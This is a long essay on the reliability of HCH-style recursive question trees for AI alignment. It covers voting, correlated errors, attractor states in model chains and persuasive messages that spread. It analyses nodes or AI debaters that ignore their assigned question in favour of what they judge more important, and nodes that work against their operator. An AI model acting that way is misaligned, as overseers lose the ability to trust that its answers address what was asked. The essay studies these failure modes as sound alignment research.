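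In one of their experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter language model to solve logic puzzles by trying out assumptions and backtracking when it hit a contradiction. It solved 95% of medium puzzles but only 64% of puzzles harder than any in its training, where guessing would give 50%. The model had help that a node in weak HCH lacks, because every page included the original puzzle. Hugh's copies would have the same advantage if every subquestion came with his full question, including the icy road.

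Another experiment used Go on a 4×4 board. A small network had to prove who wins from a given position by calling itself on the positions that follow, much as in Christiano's chess procedure. The researchers trained it on proofs averaging 35 pages and tested it on proofs averaging 316. It got 38.5% of the longer proofs right in every detail. A chain-of-thought network of the same size got 1.0% right, and one that replaced finished work with short summaries got 5.6%.

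The recursive network did far better than the alternatives, but only 38.5% of its long proofs were free of mistakes. If mistakes on different pages were independent, that would correspond to about one faulty page in 330. This rate doesn't reflect how mistakes compound, because the network was always given the correct results of earlier steps.

Naming the right winner was much easier than reaching it through a valid proof. On positions like those in training, the chain-of-thought network, running on its own, named the right winner in 96.9% of runs but did so through a valid proof in only 81.6%. For the recursive network, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Checking only the top-level answer would have missed most of the difference between the two networks.

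If one page in 330 has a mistake, a 10,000-page proof would almost always contain mistakes. A tree that size would need far more reliable nodes, or some way to remove mistakes as they arise, such as voting among repeated answers.

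## A million steps without an error: when voting keeps mistakes from building up

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model complete 1,048,575 consecutive steps without a mistake by taking a vote among its answers at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575. Language models that write out the whole solution at once usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate drops to zero with more disks.

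The researchers made fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that always works. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returned its move and the new position, and the system passed the answer that won the vote to the next step. The steps form a chain, like Ought's relay, but each call has an isolated context, like a node in HCH.

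### Winning by three votes

The system kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Requiring a lead of k votes then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer:

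| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A run a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. To make them more so, the researchers threw out any answer that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (words or parts of words). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model had become confused early on and was going in circles. They were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to cluster on the same steps. If mistakes were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run, but the count was much higher when the researchers kept the long answers and repaired the badly formatted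 ones.

One step still needed 18 votes. In the sample answers for the two wrong candidates, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved the same wrong disk. But the two answers recorded different positions afterward, so the system counted their votes separately.

### Forecasting the run from a sample

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps. They then used the formula to calculate that gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of a flawless run, which would take a little over three million answers. They also calculated that this model would be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial models they considered. In the full run, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third vote, as the theory predicted.

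A small test predicted a very long run, for reasons that mostly don't carry over to HCH. The error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. They also knew the right path in advance, so they could test the model on a position from step 900,000 without running the steps before it. Nobody can test a subanswer from a tree of depth 39 that way. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so the researchers could count votes by checking for exact matches. They had also supplied the strategy and the division into steps.

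A smaller experiment came closer to HCH because the model itself split the problems into simpler ones, down to a fixed depth of five. Other calls voted on the splits and the answers. The problems were multiplications, which also have one right answer, and with enough votes the system solved all of those with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, made a similar forecast for a more ordinary task, reconciling a ledger of transactions. They measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its context filled up, and how much information each handover lost. From this they predicted the success rate of a chain of agents that each handled five transactions. The actual rate was within nine percentage points of the forecast for ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They tested one model on one task, but their forecast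 had to account for information lost in handovers, whereas every call in the Hanoi run received the complete position.

### Fourteen checkers but not fifteen

Voting did much worse on another puzzle with one right path. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places by sliding and jumping along a line. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave the models a strategy and again used separate calls for each move. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle this often:

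| Checkers of each color | Moves | No voting | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The perfect score at 14 checkers would not have led anyone to expect total failure at 15 or near-perfect success at 16. The model was almost never wrong on most steps, but at 15 checkers it was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those steps, it typically miscounted a long row of identical checkers and added one. When most votes contain the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

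A random sample of steps can easily miss this. Suppose the model always gets 254 of 255 steps right but gets the other one wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way. The average error rate is 0.24%. With a lead of three votes, the Hanoi formula predicts near-certain success at that rate, but the real chance of success is 23%.

Lookahead helped because it let the model reach the hard steps from a different starting point. If the votes on a step disagreed, the system asked the model to work out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counted their answers for the disputed step. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. In most cases, the method used four to six times as much text as plain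 voting. For HCH, this suggests asking copies differently worded questions instead of repeating the same one, although the person at the node would have to notice which questions need rewording.

### Voting on good intentions

Nine years before the Hanoi run, Christiano proposed a similar idea for systems like HCH and called it reliability amplification. His main concern was that a node might stop trying to help its operator, or might even work against them. One such node could spoil the whole result, and a large tree is likely to contain one.

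He suggested consulting three copies at a time. The copies talk for a while, then each proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. If each copy is bad with probability ε, the probability that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. If only one is bad, the outcome depends on whether the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good. The overall failure rate falls to around 3ε² if they can, but stays at about ε if the choice is no better than random.

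Christiano thought this was harder than ordinary voting between computers for several reasons. There may be many good answers and no obvious way to settle on one. Three copies of Hugh, for example, might give three sensible but different pieces of advice about his car. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and the copies with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't get the failure rate below 1%. On a longer project, the copies also have to agree on a plan, because the others can't take over a plan that exists only in one copy's head. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also sway the vote.

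The discussion also uses up working time, so voting makes a system more reliable but less capable, while delegation does the opposite. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that alternating the two would improve both reliability and capability.

A commenter pointed out that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If a question turns nearly every copy bad, voting makes failure more likely, as it did on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. So voting could protect Hugh from a copy that goes wrong at random, but not from a question that makes nearly every copy go wrong.

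### A threshold at one in nine

Voting takes place inside the tree, so the nodes that count the votes can make mistakes too. In a simple model of this, each leaf, or node at the bottom of the tree, errs with probability e. Every higher node asks three copies the same question and reports the majority answer, but with probability e it reports the wrong answer regardless of the votes. The mistakes are independent, and there are two possible answers.

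If each subanswer is wrong with probability q, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³. One layer up, the error rate is

q′ = e + (1 − e)(3q² − 2q³).

To find out where this settles, it is easier to follow the chance of a right answer, r = 1 − q. It changes from layer to layer according to

r′ = (1 − e)(3r² − 2r³).

Setting r′ equal to r gives either r = 0, where every answer is wrong, or

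2r² − 3r + 1/(1 − e) = 0, so r = (3 ± √(9 − 8/(1 − e)))/4.

The square root is real only if 8/(1 − e) is at most 9, which means e is at most 1/9, or about 11.1%. The error rate levels off below that threshold and rises toward 100% above it.

| Layers above the leaves | Wrong if e = 0.10 | Wrong if e = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
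| 20 | 16.7% | 36.3% |
| 25 | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| 30 | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| 40 | 16.7% | more than 99.9% |

With e = 0.10, the error rate settles at 1/6. The equation also has a solution at 1/3, which is a tipping point. If the leaves faced harder questions and got more than a third of them wrong, the error rate would climb toward 100%, even if each higher node still made a mistake of its own only 10% of the time.

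A tester would need about 1,400 runs of each tree to have an 80% chance of telling them apart from their final answers at depth two, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each run has 13 nodes, so that is more than 18,000 nodes per tree. Even a clear result of 13.9% against 17.7% wouldn't show that one tree levels off and the other collapses. Predicting that takes the model's equation. The tester could measure e directly on single nodes, as Meyerson and colleagues did, with about 3,800 questions for each tree, and then use the equation to predict how the tree behaves at greater depths. This works only if nodes at every depth have the same error rate.

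Real trees could do better than this one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of passing votes up from nine workers through three team leads. If each lead reports only the majority, five right votes out of nine can still lose, as when the teams split 3–0, 1–2 and 1–2. If the leads pass up vote counts instead, no information about the vote is lost. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) derives thresholds for more complicated networks in which agents check each other's work, but its theory covers only agents that return nothing when they fail. It leaves out confident mistakes and failures that agents share.

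### When all three copies are wrong

Hugh might add up a column of figures wrongly once in ten tries, and two other copies of him would usually outvote the mistake. But if he always forgets to include insurance, all three copies will forget it, and voting won't correct the error.

To add this to the model, suppose that with probability c the three copies give the same answer, right or wrong, and otherwise answer independently. The majority is then wrong with probability cq + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³), and the same steps as before give a threshold of

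e = (1 − c)/(9 − c).

| How often the copies answer as one (c) | Highest tolerable error rate per node |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0 |

The tree with e = 0.10, which was stable before, becomes unstable once c exceeds 1/9. If the copies always give the same answer, voting corrects nothing and each layer adds its own mistakes. A tree of depth 40 would then be wrong about a third of the time, even if each node erred only 1% of the time.

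Some builders of voting systems assume this problem is small. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) treats errors from separate calls as independent, and calculates that five voters, each wrong 5% of the time, would reach a wrong majority 0.11% of the time. Errors in the Hanoi run came close to being independent. In two separate passes over 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. Its mistakes were slips on an easy, fully specified task.

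Mistakes of judgment seem to be shared much more often. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When one model voted repeatedly on the same case, the estimated correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and an average of 0.84, where 1 means that the votes fail together. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model barely improved the decisions.

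For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. According to Li and Hai's formula, if each voter is wrong 20% of the time, this correlation would leave even an infinitely large committee wrong about 14% of the time, because adding voters doesn't remove the part of the error they all share.

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same question. With reasoning on, the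 wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, for example 77% of the time instead of 65% on difficult science questions. Reasoning also made mistakes rarer, and the two effects roughly canceled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off.

A majority vote can reject the right answer even when some voters gave it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

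The voters in HCH are all copies of one person, though a person's answers vary a little from one attempt to the next. In three large real-world guessing contests, averaging several guesses by one person improved accuracy, but averaging many of them was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people. In Ought's relay, 41 different people missed the bug, and copies of one person would be even less likely to notice what the others had missed.

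*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) bears more directly on faithfulness. It reports an experiment in which language models tried to vote as individual voters would. Over five runs, Claude cast the same vote for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama for 84% to 90%. For the voters whom the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one, because the models had systematically misjudged what some people wanted.

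Testers can measure shared mistakes by asking every question twice. If a node is wrong 10% of the time, both answers will be wrong in about 1% of cases if its errors are independent, and in 10% if it always fails on the same questions. A few hundred questions would be enough to distinguish these extremes without running a deep tree, but only where testers know the right answers. When they ask copies of Hugh what he would really want, for example, they can see whether the copies agree but not whether they are all wrong.

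## Messages that settle into recurring forms: the attractor argument

Voting can't remove a habit that every copy shares, and a habit too weak to notice in one step may matter a great deal after forty. If Hugh tends to pass on slightly gloomier news than he receives, the news may be very gloomy by the time it reaches the top. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asked in 2021 how far such habits would determine a deep tree's output. He called much of his answer speculation. One commenter thought it the best account so far of HCH's main problems, but expected human incompetence at running giant bureaucracies to do more damage.

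Steiner considered weak HCH with perfect copies, about two weeks of working time per node, and a tree that always finishes. Any fault he found would therefore be in HCH itself, and more accurate imitation of the person wouldn't fix it.

### Sets of messages that lead back to themselves

An attractor, in Steiner's sense, is a relatively small set of possible messages where a person who reads any message in the set will write a message that is also in the set. The simplest example is the empty message, provided that a person who gets no question writes nothing. Very sad text would be another, if reading it reliably led the person to write more of it. Attractors can also be good, since reading a well-thought-out answer might help the next node write one.

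Questions on their way down the tree fit this definition. A node writes its first subquestion before it has read any subanswers, so that subquestion depends only on the node's own question, q, and can be written as f(q). The copy below receives f(q) and asks f(f(q)), and so on. Steiner imagines a person who, when asked about malaria vaccines, asks a copy about malaria drugs, and when asked about malaria drugs, asks a copy about vaccines, so the tree never finishes. In a tree that does finish, every line of questions ends with a node that asks nothing, but sadness or a fixed idea could still be passed down through many layers first.

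Answers passed up the tree are different. Hugh's advice at the top depends on his question and all three subanswers, so a gloomy estimate for the gearbox doesn't force him to write gloomy advice. Even his second subquestion depends on the answer to his first, and therefore on the whole subtree that produced it. Steiner thought there was almost certainly no small set of answers such that a person given subanswers from the set would always reply with an answer from it, whatever the question.

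He therefore loosened the definition. A *probable attractor* is a set of messages that leads back to itself with high probability, given how the other influences on the person usually vary. If the chance of escape is 2% at each layer, the attractor's average lifetime is 50 layers, and 45% of messages stay in it for at least 40. The lifetime can also be infinite if the chance of escape falls fast enough, perhaps because the messages grow gloomier from layer to layer. If the chance is 10% at the first layer and halves at each layer after that, about 81% of messages never escape.

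Steiner couldn't decide whether probable attractors are common. They seem common if one adds a little noise to a system with true attractors, but rare if one imagines that every disturbance pushes the system into the worst nearby state.

### Ordinary human nature, intensified

Steiner had four guesses about what the attractors would be for people:

- **Framings.** If the top question treats the car purely as a matter of money, the copies below will discuss money and their answers will make that seem natural. With a different prompt, Hugh might just as easily have started with safety.
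- **Arguments for doing something else.** A copy might find a convincing reason to drop the question and work on another, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important not to pass on.
- **Emotional tone.** Sad messages might produce sad replies. Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on a game of "emotional telephone".
- **Content too tempting not to share.** A very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory could get through even if the person had sensibly resolved to stick to the question.

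Only the last seemed to him automatically bad.

An attractor lasts only if the next person's ordinary reactions bring a message back to the pattern when it strays a little. A precisely tuned pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into copying it would not last, because one small copying mistake could stop it from working. Christiano's "virus" answer has the same weakness if it depends on exact wording. Gloom doesn't, because most ways of describing a gloomy situation are gloomy. Steiner concluded that the attractors to worry about would look like ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11".

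In a later discussion, he contrasted attractors with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Designers can almost never eliminate adversarial examples completely, but these matter little if nobody is searching for them. A small change to the system may remove attractors, but the copies find them without an adversary, just by reacting normally. The other participant had been thinking of the flashing lights and said the argument significantly changed their mind.

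Steiner expected harm even though an intensified version of a normal person could still give good answers. Good answers to different questions have little in common, he argued, whereas sadness or a conspiracy theory can attach to almost any question. The kinds of message that last longest would then reflect people's psychological weaknesses rather than the quality of their reasoning. He thought this would matter most when people tried to change their minds about something subjective. Attractors are most likely to take hold when someone asks copies to search as widely as possible for arguments that might transform their outlook. That is worrying for faithfulness, because a tree meant to work out what Hugh really wants has to conduct such a search.

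### Why a shallow test can miss them

How much attractors matter depends on how many layers the tree has compared with how many layers messages take to converge. In a simple model of one line of messages, an ordinary message has a 1% chance of falling into the attractor at each layer. A message in the attractor has a 50% chance of escaping at the next layer in one tree, and a 0.1% chance in another.

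| Depth | In the attractor, if escape is easy | In the attractor, if escape is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 32% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 90% |

Reliably telling the two trees apart at depth two would take about 11,000 runs of each. Planting messages would take far fewer, as with transmission rates, but the tester has to know which messages to plant. It is harder to make up the message that Hugh's habits would naturally lead to after forty rounds of writing and reading his own work than to make up a wrong price for a gearbox.

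### Whether human research has the same problem

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued in reply for imitating people. In her view, if we could plausibly find a solution to the alignment problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of us will find it too. If the imitation is doomed to end up in a strange attractor, so is our own research. She noted that this might fail if the imitation differs from real research in important respects, for example because each node remembers only two weeks of work. It might also fail if reliable imitation is harder than some other approach, or if too little time is left when it starts.

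Steiner agreed that a normal human life can also have probable attractors, but he saw three differences. HCH is a psychological "monoculture", its messages carry far less information than a person's memory carries from one day to the next, and each node is expected to return "an answer", while a person's state of mind on waking doesn't have to be one.

Kosoy denied that the third was a real constraint. She would ask the top node for the most useful thoughts about alignment it could produce in a million rounds. The node would ask a copy for the best thoughts after 999,999 rounds, study them, and use the remaining time to improve on them. To avoid the monoculture, she proposed imitating several people at once, perhaps the whole community of AI risk researchers posting on a forum. She wouldn't include the entire world, because a hostile AI elsewhere in it might influence the result. Steiner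 still expected uniformity to make attractors pull in more messages, last longer and become weirder.

Kosoy's argument is a good reply to the claim that attractors ruin any long chain of thinkers, since human knowledge has survived being passed on for centuries. It gives less support to her own proposal. A chain of a million rounds is 25,000 times as long as the chains in a tree of depth 40, and one text has to carry everything from each round to the next. A node in weak HCH also can't go back past the text it receives, while researchers can return to an old book or repeat an experiment and so escape what their teachers came to believe.

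### A guarantee that comes too late

Another commenter proposed applying the mathematics to the tree's complete behavior instead of to single messages. Suppose messages can be at most 10 kilobytes long. A policy is then a table with a reply for every possible message. To turn any such table T into a new table F(T), one shows the person each message, lets them consult T as often as they like, and records their replies. Then HCH₁ is F(HCH₀), HCH₂ is F(HCH₁), and so on.

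If the person always responds to the same input in the same way, some table must eventually recur, because there are only finitely many, and the sequence repeats from then on. If the cycle has length one, extra layers stop making a difference. The cycle could also be longer. For example, if Hugh always rejected the advice he got from below, the answer might be to sell the car at even depths and keep it at odd depths.

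The guarantee is useless for forecasting because the cycle may start extremely late. Even ten possible messages allow ten billion tables. With 10 kilobytes of plain text, there are about 10²¹⁰⁷² possible messages, and the number of tables is that number raised to the power of itself. The commenter acknowledged that convergence could be very slow, and thought that training each layer on a random mix of earlier ones would lead to a stable distribution.

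Steiner answered that he cared less about exact fixed points than about properties that carry over from the subanswers a person reads to the answer they write. A fixed point may also be something nobody wanted. His post opens with a scene from Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry tries to factor a number with a time machine. He plans to read a guess in a note from his future self, correct it if it is wrong, and send the result back, expecting the right factors to be the only consistent outcome. The note reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". It frightens Harry so much that he copies it and sends it back, which is also consistent.

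### Fifty rounds of telephone

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized a way of studying such chains in 1932. One participant reads a text and reproduces it, the next works from that version, and so on. In his best-known example, British participants retold a Native American legend, which became shorter and more conventional. Later experiments found that chains sometimes converge even when they start from very different material. But each link in these chains is a different person, so the experiments don't show where a chain of copies of one person would end up.

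In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of this kind with copies of a language model. They used six models and 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The first copy in each chain had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy then did the same task on the result, and so on for 50 steps. They ran each combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains, and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

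One chain started with an angry message to a man who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship over the same accusations, but the insults had become a calm list of the man's faults. When copies of the model took inspiration from each other's texts instead, the result was a tribute to authentic human connection, and when they continued each other's texts, it was a farewell to a dear friend who had died.

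Toxicity fell to nearly zero very quickly. Positivity barely changed in the rephrasing chains but shifted more in the other two tasks. Convergence was generally stronger when the instructions gave more freedom. For HCH, this suggests that asking the price of a gearbox is safer than asking what Hugh values, because a narrow question leaves each copy less room to add its own material. The results also provide some data on Steiner's idea of emotional telephone, though from models rather than people.

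To locate the attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, applying this rule repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s), which they took as the attractor's position. They used 1 − s as its strength. With I = 4 and s = 0.2, for example, a text that starts at 10 gets to 6 after 50 steps and 5.2 after 100, on its way to 5. They found an attractor in every case, but any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one, so the strength is more informative than the presence of an attractor.

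Results after one step usually predicted the final results poorly. In most cases, the texts' properties at later steps differed significantly from those after one step, especially in the freer tasks. On one starting text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

The first ten steps were much more useful. When Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from only those steps, the texts had generally moved toward the predicted positions by step 50. They judged this from graphs, and one prediction fell outside the plotted range. This is still the best evidence here that a fairly short test can forecast a long chain. Ten steps out of 50 correspond to eight layers out of 40. A tree of depth eight with a branching of three has 9,841 nodes, which is a lot for people but not for language models.

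Some changes came with little warning. In one chain about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players, Mistral-7B wrote 12 hashtags at step 13 and 283 at step 14. By step 45, the text consisted only of hashtags with brief descriptions. A straight line fitted to the first ten steps can't predict a jump like that. The researchers had also removed Mistral's hashtags before their main analysis.

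Paraphrasing can also end in a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row and found that each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster, for example, "safeguard to prevent" became "protection to stop" and then changed back. On a scale where 1 means an exact return to the wording from two rounds earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama3-70B 0.60. The setup encouraged repetition because the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round.

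A two-round test would have shown two differently worded paraphrases and suggested that the variety would continue. The cycle is harmless in itself, since the models that repeated themselves most also tended to preserve the meaning best. It persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. This is weak evidence against Kosoy's idea of imitating several people, since models trained on similar text may have more in common than people do.

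### Models left to talk to themselves

The AI company Anthropic found an attractor when it connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. It described the results in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on its testing. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis (one conversation included 2,725 spirals) or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model for it.

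The early turns predicted the subject of the conversations but not how they would end. When the copies could end a conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, having moved through the same philosophy and thanks but not reached the bliss. Someone who had seen only those conversations would have expected longer ones to be polite discussions of consciousness too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects back a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. This matches Steiner's picture of a normal disposition being amplified.

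These conversations differ from HCH because the copies had no question to answer and could read everything written so far. But the model sometimes drifted even when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, it still reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended in Buddhist-sounding verse. The drift was welcome there because it led away from crime, but an HCH tree that drifted away from the subject of Hugh's car would be useless to him.

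The end state also changes from model to model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later tests at Anthropic, which ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Sonnet 4's most common topic was consciousness, at about 72%. Opus 4.6 talked most about whether its own words were a performance, and Claude Mythos Preview talked most about uncertainty. This fits Steiner's remark that changing the system can remove an attractor. An experiment with one person, or with a model in place of a person, may therefore be of little use for predicting where somebody else's tree would settle.

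Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in more ordinary discussions. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves. The conversations started alike and then diverged, so it was hard to predict from the opening messages where each model would end up. Knowing which model was talking helped more, because each model's final messages had a recognizable style on every topic, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The numerical evidence is weaker. The researchers treated any score above 1 as a sign that a model's final messages were separate from those of its nearest neighbor. But two groups with the same center and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. It is also unclear whether the conversations had settled by turn 20, when the debates stopped.

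When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way toward its partner's usual end state, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way and got its partners to comment more on the conversation itself. The models also moved in directions that led toward neither end state. So if Kosoy put several people in each node, testers would have to test the group together, because they couldn't predict its behavior by averaging what each person does alone.

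Ko and Geiping also describe 2026 work by Bricknell, who found several distinct end states in the model DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the starting conversations. In such a case, a tester can predict the end state from the early messages, but only after seeing where similar conversations lead.

Testers could get that experience without building a full tree, because an attractor acts along a line of messages. They could follow one question down 40 layers, then send an answer back up the same path. At each layer, two small trees of depth two would supply the other subanswers. With a branching factor of three, this takes about 1,080 nodes, or 270 hours of work at fifteen minutes per node, instead of 18 quintillion nodes. The test would probably underestimate the danger, because in a real deep tree the other two subanswers would also have come up through dozens of layers and might have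 drifted the same way.

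## Messages that spread because they persuade

A test that follows one line of copies through forty layers could find an attractor, but it involves only about a thousand nodes. It would probably miss a danger Wentworth described, which comes from having an enormous number of messages to choose from. In the discussion of his 2022 attack on factored cognition, he imagined a node far down the tree that ignores its question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, adding an argument. If the argument is convincing enough, the nodes above pass the message on whether or not it is true.

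Suppose the copy of Hugh who should be estimating upkeep writes that cars of this make have a hidden fault and that Hugh must stop driving today. The copy above has fifteen minutes and can't see how the writer reached this conclusion. A careful, well-meaning copy may well repeat the warning, because leaving out a true one could be disastrous, while repeating a false one adds only a sentence.

In a very large tree, many nodes will write messages like this. Nodes higher up receive these messages and have to choose what to include. Each choice favors messages with high memetic fitness, meaning those that readers are likely to pass on. Wentworth argued that this selection happens even if every node is doing its best.

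As an extreme case, suppose every node passed on the most convincing message from its part of the tree. The message that reached the top would be the best of 40 in a tree of depth 3 and the best of 18 quintillion in a tree of depth 40. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve, the first message would be about two standard deviations above the average and the second about nine. The real gap would be smaller because copies of one person would often write the same thing, but a shallow test would still be unlikely to contain a message nearly as persuasive as the second.

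Wentworth expected a milder version of this to affect ordinary answers. People tend to play down evidence against what they have written, and an answer that mentions no doubts sounds more convincing. If one copy prices the gearbox at $1,800 and another says the garages disagree, the $1,800 answer is more likely to reach Hugh.

### Answering a more important question

Sometimes a node might be right to ignore its question. Joe Collman made a related argument in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge decides which system gets the reward. Collman argued that a judge who cares about consequences wants to make whichever decision is best for the world, and will act on that instead of the instruction to pick the best answer when the stakes are high enough. With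 extremely capable debaters, the stakes are always high, because they could use the same space to say something far more valuable than an answer to the question, and what they say will rarely have much to do with it.

In Collman's example, the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice answers 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. A reader objected that the judge could use Bob's advice and still pick Alice's answer. Collman replied that the debaters also learn from the judge's choice what to say next time. If debaters were asked when to have lunch while the building was on fire, few judges would reward the one who answered "one o'clock" over the one who mentioned the fire.

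Collman was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for ideal debaters and judges of this kind, but less sure how much it matters in practice. He left HCH for later because he found it less clear-cut. Unlike a debate judge, a node in HCH isn't training anybody, so it has no reason to reward good behavior. It can also often answer the question and give a warning together, as in "$700 a year, and get the brakes checked". But it can send back only its answer, and if space is short, a conscientious node might leave out the $700 to make room for the warning.

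If the warning about the brakes is true, Hugh will be glad to have it, but he can no longer tell from a missing answer whether something has gone wrong. Collman made the same point about debate. If a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question, then ignoring it is weaker evidence of misbehavior. A test of faithfulness therefore has to check whether the person at the top would have wanted the change of subject, not just count how often a tree stays on topic.

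### A one-in-a-million message

A simple model shows when such messages reach the top. Each node asks b subquestions and writes a message of this kind on its own with probability m. It passes on each one that it receives with probability p, the transmission rate. Let r be the chance that a node on one layer sends such a message up. A given subanswer then fails to set off the node above with probability 1 − pr, and all b subanswers fail with probability (1 − pr)ᵇ. The node above also has to avoid writing a message of its own, so its chance of sending one is

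r′ = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − pr)ᵇ.

Nodes at the bottom receive no subanswers, so for them r = m. The table shows how often the top node outputs the message if each node asks three subquestions and m is one in a million.

| Depth | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 in a million | 8.1 in a million |
| 20 | 8.9 in a million | 1.0% |
| 25 | 9.4 in a million | 7.0% |
| 30 | 9.6 in a million | 36% |
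| 35 | 9.8 in a million | 70% |
| 40 | 9.9 in a million | 76% |

While r is small, the message builds up or dies out like the mistakes in the first toy model, with a multiplier of about bp per layer. The threshold is therefore p = 1/b, which is one in three here and would be one in ten in Christiano's imagined tree with ten questions per node.

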